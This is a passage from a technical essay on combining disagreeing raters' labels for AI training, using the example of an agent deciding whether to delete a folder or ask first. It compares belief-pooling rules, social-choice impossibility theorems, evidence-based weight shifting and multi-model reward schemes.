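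A fair sample can still mislead if it is small. Suppose the agent fails on 6% of copies, and each rater watches eight random clips. About 61% of raters will see no failures (0.94⁸ = 0.61), and the other 39% will see at least one, for an observed failure rate of 12.5% or more. If raters assume that the rate they saw is the true rate, 61% will choose A and 39% will choose B, even though A is better for all of them at the true rate. This is almost the same split that the raters' guesses about backups produced without the demonstrations.

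It is therefore better to show everyone the same clips and add a count from a larger test, such as "The agent botched 60 of 1,000 copies." The clips show what a failure looks like, and the count shows how common it is. The developer should also say how they chose the clips.

Demonstrations also go out of date. If the agent botches 20% of copies today but will botch only 4% after training, raters who see an accurate demonstration will choose B, while raters with the ideal belief, which is about the trained agent, would choose A. Collecting labels in several rounds reduces this problem but doesn't make the old labels correct. The developer should record which version of the agent raters saw and collect new labels when the agent's failure rate crosses the raters' switching points.

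Modelling beliefs is more useful when the labels already exist, or when raters couldn't make sense of a log or a demonstration. But a mistake in the belief model is hard to notice, because the same labels can fit several combinations of beliefs and values. Demonstrations are easier to check, because the developer can afterward ask raters how often they think the agent botches a copy and compare their answers with the test record.

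## Combining labels when beliefs still differ

Some raters will still disagree about the facts after they have read the standard description, seen its source and watched the agent work. The developer then has to decide what to do with their labels. In the first version of the folder example, sixty raters put the chance that there is no backup at 0.05 and forty put it at 0.30. All of them count an interruption as a loss of 10 and losing the only copy as a loss of 100.

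The simplest option is to pool the labels as they are, in which case deleting wins by 60 to 40. This result shows what these people would choose today, but it is a good guide to the better response only if they want the same thing and make independent mistakes.

### Pooling beliefs and values separately

If the developer has asked for each rater's probability and costs, another option is to combine the probabilities into one, combine the costs into one set, and only then work out which response has the smaller expected loss. Combining the probabilities is called belief pooling. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) defines the two standard rules. Linear pooling takes a weighted average:

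$$p = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

Geometric pooling multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, does the same for every other possibility, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When there are only two possibilities, a backup or no backup, this is the same as averaging the log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i w_i \ln \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

If all 100 raters have equal weight, the mean is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.15. The two groups' log-odds are −2.94 and −0.85. Their weighted average is −2.11, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.109.

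| Rule | Pooled p | Expected loss of A (delete) | Expected loss of B (ask) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | Delete |
| Log-odds | 0.109 | 10.9 | 10 | Ask |
| Mean | 0.15 | 15 | 10 | Ask |

The median does not reflect how worried the forty are, so they could raise their estimate from 0.30 to 0.90 without changing it. The mean and log-odds pooling do depend on the size of the estimates, but log-odds pooling only narrowly favors asking. It would have favored deleting if 65 raters, rather than 60, had said 0.05. The mean would have favored deleting only if more than 80 had said 0.05.

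Log-odds pooling is also very sensitive to answers near zero. If three of the sixty had written 0.1% instead of 5%, the pooled probability would fall below 0.10 and the choice would switch to deleting. A single answer of exactly zero would make the pooled probability zero, whatever the other 99 raters answered. Since many people write 0% when they mean "very unlikely", a developer who uses this rule should set a minimum, such as 1%, before seeing the answers.

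In return, log-odds pooling handles new evidence better. Suppose the agent finds that the backup program is switched off, and everyone agrees that this is four times as likely if the folder has no backup as if it has one. The sixty should then raise their estimate from 0.05 to 0.17, and the forty from 0.30 to 0.63. Averaging the new estimates gives 0.36, but averaging the old ones to get 0.15 and then applying the evidence gives 0.41. Log-odds pooling gives 0.33 in either order.

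*Consensus in Motion* (2025) uses the term dynamic rationality for the requirement that pooling and updating give the same result in either order. Linear pooling meets it when everyone gave the new evidence the same probability beforehand, but people who disagree about backups seldom did. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) proves more generally that a group must pool beliefs geometrically and values linearly if it is to maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule, provided its preferences meet some mild conditions.

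Another argument for geometric pooling applies when raters start from the same beliefs and each then learns something privately. An ideal observer would treat their announced probabilities as evidence, and *Support for Geometric Pooling* shows that, under certain assumptions, this observer would arrive at a geometric pool.

Neither kind of averaging is right for every case, though. Suppose two raters both start at 0.10, and each then sees a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 0.30. Together, the two pieces of evidence support a probability of 0.62, but any average of 0.30 and 0.30 is 0.30. Averaging works better when raters have mostly seen the same evidence and interpreted it differently.

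### Unequal weights and outside estimates

Separating beliefs from values lets a developer give more weight to an expert's estimate of the backup rate without giving more weight to the expert's dislike of interruptions.

The developer can set the weights fairly by having raters estimate the backup rate for groups of folders that someone has already checked, then scoring their answers. Suppose the sixty do better and the developer doubles their weight, which gives them 75% of the total. The mean falls to 0.11, so asking is still the better choice, but log-odds pooling gives 0.08, which makes deleting better. Because the weights and the pooling rule can change the result, the developer should choose both before looking at the labels.

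If good records exist, the developer can use them in place of the raters' beliefs. If 300 of 1,000 similar folders had no backup, the estimate should be close to 0.30. Giving the raters' mean half the weight would lower it to 0.225, probably for no good reason, since few raters have seen anywhere near 1,000 such folders. Raters' estimates are more useful when records are scarce or cover a different kind of computer.

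When the estimate comes from outside, the raters affect the result only through their values, which set the switching point. A panel with real authority would first have to accept the records.

### What separation costs

Pooling beliefs and values separately can overrule a unanimous vote, as the third version of the folder example shows. Half the raters combine p = 0.05 with a loss of 100, and the other half combine p = 0.45 with a loss of 20, so everyone votes for deleting. But at the averages of 0.25 and 60, asking has the smaller expected loss (10 against 15), so a developer who pools separately will choose asking.

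This can't happen in the first version, because everyone has the same costs. If every rater's p is below 0.10, the mean is below 0.10 too. The conflict requires differences in both beliefs and values, and in that case no clever formula can remove it. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, summarizes two theorems that show this. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that no method of group choice can meet all these conditions:

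- The group maximizes expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one set of values.
- Its probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on the members' values.
- It never chooses an option if every member prefers some other available option.
- No single member dictates its probabilities.

Mongin found a similar problem in 1995 without requiring the group to pool beliefs and values separately. If the group maximizes expected utility and follows every unanimous preference, its preferences must be those of one member, unless all members have the same beliefs or the same values.

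Gilboa and colleagues avoid this result by respecting fewer unanimous preferences. They call an option a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It doesn't apply to the duel or the third version of the folder example, where people agree on a choice but not on the odds. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of the members' values.

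The proof starts with an event that every member gives a probability of one half, such as a coin landing heads. One bet pays a prize on heads, and another pays the same prize on tails. Every member is indifferent between these bets, so the group must be too, and it must therefore also give heads a probability of one half.

Next, suppose each member considers two events, E and F, equally likely, though members may disagree about how likely that is. The group has to consider them equally likely too. To see why, suppose it gave E a probability of 0.30 and F a probability of 0.20. Toss a coin, and bet on E if it lands heads and against F if it lands tails. A member who gives both events probability q has a chance of winning of

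$$\tfrac{1}{2} q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

but the group's figure would be ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.55. This contradicts the first step, in which the group had to agree with a probability of one half that everyone shared.

The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for it. Similar mixtures show that this dependence must be linear, so the group's probability is a weighted sum of theirs. The weights add up to 1 because everyone gives an event that is certain to happen a probability of 1. The formal proof builds the mixtures from the events themselves, which requires that people can divide any event into less likely ones. For values, the proof relies on a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It shows that when people agree on the odds and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, the group's values must be a weighted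 sum of the members' values.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They can even be negative, though stronger conditions can rule this out. Brandl adds further conditions that leave only one method, which is to average everyone's beliefs equally, rescale each person's values so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1, and add up the rescaled values.

Rescaling changes the result in the third version. An interruption is 0.1 times as bad as losing the only copy for the first half of the raters and 0.5 times as bad for the second half, or 0.30 on average. At the mean belief of 0.25, deleting now has the smaller expected loss. Brandl acknowledges that rescaling makes sense only if the outcomes include the best and worst things that could happen to each person. Losing a folder is far from the worst thing that could happen to anyone, so it is better here to ask raters how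 bad each outcome is on a common scale, such as money or minutes of work, even though money doesn't mean the same to everyone.

### Objections to the restricted condition

People may agree on the odds only because each of them lacks some information. Brandl illustrates this with a race between three horses that two people consider equally likely to win. One of them privately learns that horse 1 can't run, and the other learns that horse 2 can't run. Both now think that horse 3 has a 50% chance, so they are indifferent between betting on horse 3 and betting that horse 1 or 2 will win. The restricted condition requires the group to be indifferent as well, but together they know that horse 3 is certain to win. This is known in the literature as complementary ignorance.

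Averaging their beliefs gives horse 3 a 50% chance, while geometric pooling correctly gives it 100%, because every other horse has a zero from someone. But this works only if people report a probability for each horse. If two raters each know that a different backup drive is empty, and the developer asks them only for the chance that there is no backup, they may both say 50%, and every pooling rule will return 50%. The developer would do better to have raters share what they know and then estimate again.

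Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object more generally to using one theorem to settle both how to pool beliefs and how to weigh people's interests. They regard the first as a problem about knowledge and the second as a problem of ethics, so their approach uses a separate condition for each. The condition for values applies only to events that people with very different beliefs nearly agree on, such as the spin of a roulette wheel. This condition leads to a weighted sum of people's values but does not determine how to pool their beliefs.

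Their condition for beliefs applies only to choices between options with two possible outcomes, when everyone ranks those outcomes the same way. It requires the group's probability to fall within the range of its members' probabilities. In the first version of the folder example, that allows anything from 0.05 to 0.30, which isn't precise enough for the developer to decide whether to delete. The condition would also rule out a probability of 0.40 based on good records, even though a developer should use it. But treating the two problems separately fits labelling well, since the people who know most about backups needn't be the people whose interests matter.

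Other economists have looked for a middle position on unanimous preferences. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* counts a unanimous preference only if it would stay unanimous under every belief that society could consider reasonable. If every probability from 0.05 to 0.45 is reasonable in the third version, the vote for deleting doesn't count, because half the raters would switch to asking if the probability were above 0.10. Nakada and colleagues similarly judge voting rules against a common set of beliefs.

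Brandl describes a more permissive condition from 2014, which accepts a unanimous choice if there is at least one belief that everyone could share and still make that choice. The duel fails because two men can't both have a better than 5/6 chance of winning. The folder vote passes because all the raters would still choose to delete if they shared the belief that p = 0.05. The conditions give different results even in a case as simple as the folder, so a developer who wants to overrule a unanimous vote can't justify doing so just by appealing to the theory.

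Recent results make the conflict look harder to avoid. The February 2026 version of *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* considers people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. If their tastes are diverse enough, a planner who follows every unanimous preference must ignore somebody unless everyone finds the same set of probabilities most plausible. Even two raters whose best guesses are 0.29 and 0.30 would not meet this condition.

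Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that agreement can be spurious even among people who accept the same range of probabilities. In their example, Ann and Bob both think the chance of an event could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and would give Bob the reverse. Keeping the present policy gives both of them 0. Neither is willing to say that the present policy is at least as good as the reform, because Ann would expect to gain from the reform if the chance were 0.8, and Bob would if it were 0.2. They agree on this even though the reform would lower their combined payoff by 40 whether or not the event happens.

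They suggest respecting this kind of agreement only when people rank the outcomes in the same way. It follows that for every combination of plausible beliefs, one from each member, the group's range must include some weighted average. Suppose the sixty raters in the first version say 2–8% and the forty say 20–40%. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives a pooled range of about 9–21%, which includes the switching point of 10%. The developer then knows that the raters' beliefs don't settle the choice, which a single pooled figure of 15% would hide.

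Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prove a corresponding result for people who agree on the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. It would apply to raters who accept a stated backup rate but can't decide how bad an interruption is.

The developer can also keep every unanimous preference by not requiring the group to have a single belief. The developer calculates each rater's expected loss using that rater's own p, then averages the losses. In the first version, the average loss is 15 for deleting and 10 for asking, so asking wins. In the third version, it is 7 for deleting and 10 for asking, so deleting wins, as in the unanimous vote. The amounts that raters would pay for their preferred response provide the same information. Both methods have the drawback of counting false beliefs in full.

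### Letting evidence shift the weights

So far the weights have stayed the same whatever the agent observes. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider several parties who share an agent and choose its policy in advance, each judging policies by its own beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. Critch and Russell prove that under a Pareto-optimal policy, the agent must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the agent has since observed.

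Suppose the two groups of raters start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent checks one folder and finds no backup. The sixty gave this a probability of 0.05 and the forty gave it 0.30, so the new weights are

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.05}{0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.30} = 0.2 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.4 \times 0.30}{0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.30} = 0.8$$

If the agent had found a backup, the weights would have become 0.67 and 0.33.

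The rule follows from writing out what the parties want before they know what the agent will observe. Let E₁[U₁] be the utility that party 1 expects by its own beliefs, and let o be a possible observation. Then

$$w_1 E_1[U_1] + w_2 E_2[U_2] = \sum_o \left( w_1 P_1(o)\, E_1[U_1 \mid o] + w_2 P_2(o)\, E_2[U_2 \mid o] \right)$$

A Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the left side for some pair of starting weights, so after each observation it must maximize the expression in brackets. In that expression, party 1's expected utility has weight w₁P₁(o), which is its starting weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to o. If both parties had the same beliefs, each observation would multiply their weights by the same number, leaving their ratio unchanged. Harsanyi's theorem covers this case.

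Critch and Russell illustrate the result with a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its color, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If their robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, but a robot with fixed weights can't carry it out.

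This is a bet on the color of the cake. Critch (2017) explains in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a policy isn't Pareto-optimal if it leaves room for another bet that both parties would accept. The raters' weights work the same way. The sixty expect their weight to rise from 0.60 to about 0.65 after one folder, and the forty expect theirs to rise from 0.40 to about 0.47. They can't both be right, since the weights always add up to 1.

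When everyone has the same values, the rule does the same thing as updating a linear belief pool. After one missing backup the pooled probability for the next folder is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.25, and the agent still asks. Four backups in a row would instead have given the sixty enough weight for it to delete. (Both calculations assume that each group keeps its original estimate for the next folder.)

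The effect is much stranger when annotators' values differ as well as their beliefs. Suppose the sixty count an interruption as a loss of 40, while the forty still count it as 10.

| Situation | Loss from deleting | Loss from asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 15 | 28 | Delete |
| After one missing backup, if only the belief weights shift | 25 | 28 | Delete |
| After one missing backup, if all the weights shift | 25 | 16 | Ask |

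Under the full rule, the sixty lose most of their influence over how interruptions are judged because they were wrong about backups. A missing backup is not evidence of how bad interruptions are, so that loss can be fair only if the sixty agreed to the bet.

Ordinary raters haven't agreed to let a bad forecast reduce the weight of their preferences, and nobody told them it would. Critch's theorem assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs, still disagree after taking them into account, and know which policy they have chosen. Raters who label separately never learn what the others believe, and many might change their minds if they did. Critch also notes that people might misreport their beliefs to get more influence, and that Pareto optimality isn't enough for a fair agreement, because a policy that serves only one party can be Pareto-optimal.

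The bet also depends on spurious unanimity. Whatever the cake's color, the bet gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake would give them 40. The restricted Pareto condition therefore gives no reason to approve the bet. But like Mongin's voters, people who jointly own an agent may be entitled to make the bet anyway. The rule fits best when two companies share an agent and negotiate its policy, or when a panel with authority hears the rule explained and accepts it beforehand. For raters who only supply evidence, the developer should use observations to adjust the weights on beliefs but not the weights on values.

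Shifting only the belief weights can also fail. Suppose 12% of folders have no backup, which makes asking the better choice in the first version. A record with 12% of backups missing fits an estimate of 0.05 better than one of 0.30, so over many folders the weight will move toward the sixty, and the agent will end up deleting. This happens because neither group has the right rate and the rule can only choose between them. A developer with that many observations should estimate the rate directly.

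### Keeping the split

A developer can also leave the disagreement unresolved during training. The spread of scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed lets a cautious agent avoid responses that some raters consider very harmful. In the first version, deleting has an expected loss of 30 for some raters, while the loss from asking is never more than 10, so a rule that avoids the worst score selects asking. The rule would also select asking if a single badly informed rater put p at 0.30.

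Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that a separate spread for each step doesn't show whether the same people lose every time. Suppose an agent deletes two folders, and each time sixty raters expect a loss of 5 and forty expect a loss of 30. If the same forty expect the larger loss both times, each of them expects to lose 60 in total. If a different forty expect it the second time, nobody expects to lose more than 35 in total. Each deletion has the same spread in both cases. The difference matters for an agent that takes many actions, but hardly at all for a single reply.

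Their alternative is to train a set of reward models that each represent a consistent point of view, without knowing which rater gave which label. The method starts with many candidate models and goes through the labels in random order. At each label, it keeps only the candidates that agree with it, skipping any label that none of the remaining candidates match. The candidate left at the end goes into the next set. Repeating this with new orders and small random changes to the candidates produces a varied set, because the order affects which side of each disagreement comes first. Their theoretical guarantee assumes noiseless labels, so careless labeling could be a problem in practice.

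In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead choose a set of reward models whose weighted votes match the split among raters. For the folder, models with 60% of the total weight would score deleting above asking, and the rest would score asking higher. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard, so they train one model at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. On four datasets, two to four models matched the raters' splits better than any single model that always picks one side could, and the improvement leveled off at about six models.

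They suggest three ways to use such a set. The system can show users several answers or combine them into one, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice may suit stories and pictures, where variety is welcome, but it handles disputed facts badly. It would make the agent delete 60% of such folders without asking. If 30% have no backup, the expected loss is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22, compared with 10 for always asking. If only 5% have no backup, the expected loss is 7, compared with 5 for always deleting. Whatever the real rate, random choice never beats the better of the two fixed policies.

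Letting users choose is more sensible, but they may not realize that the choice depends on their backups, and they can't tell this from the models. Halpern and colleagues note that many different populations fit the same pooled labels, so nobody can recover the real groups of raters from those labels.

When raters disagree about a fact, a response is often better if it states how the answer depends on that fact. An assistant giving advice can write, "If you have a backup, you can delete this folder. If not, copy it first." The user probably knows more about their own backups than any rater does. An agent can check the backup log itself, delete the folder if the log lists a copy, and ask otherwise. If checking adds a loss of 1 and raters count an interruption as 10, the expected loss is 1 + 10p, which is 1.5 for the sixty and 4 for the forty. All 100 therefore prefer checking first to either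 deleting or asking straight away. Checking first also wins every vote in the second and third versions.

This response can win only if it is among the responses that raters compare, so a developer who finds a factual disagreement should consider adding one like it before doing any elaborate pooling. If the agent or the user can check the fact, nobody has to decide whose guess should count. The response won't help if neither can check, as with many forecasts, and one that depends on six conditions may be harder to use than one with a sensible default.

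### Matching the option to the purpose

| Option | Result in the first version | Purpose it suits | Data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the labels as they are | Delete, 60 to 40 | Recording current choices, or finding the better response when raters share values and make independent errors | Labels only | A shared misconception can win, and the size of the losses doesn't count |
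| Pool beliefs and values separately | Ask with the mean or log-odds, delete with the median | Finding the better response when raters know something useful | Each rater's probability and costs | The result depends on the pooling rule and the scale for costs, and can overrule a unanimous vote |
| Replace beliefs with an outside estimate | Delete below 10%, ask above | Finding the better response when good records exist | Records, plus each rater's costs | The records may cover the wrong cases |
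| Average each rater's own expected loss | Ask | Following people's wishes as they stand | The amount each rater would pay for their choice | False beliefs count in full, and spurious unanimity stands |
| Let evidence shift all the weights | Ask, but delete after four backups in a row | Running a shared agent for parties who agreed to this in advance | Beliefs, costs, starting weights and later observations | People lose influence over values because they were wrong about facts |
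| Keep several reward models | 60% of the weight for deleting, 40% for asking | Serving people with different tastes | Several labels on each pair | It treats a fact that someone could check as a matter of taste |
| State or check the condition | Delete if there is a backup, otherwise ask | Handling a fact that the user or the agent can check | A response that includes the condition | It doesn't help if nobody can check, and many conditions make it hard to use |
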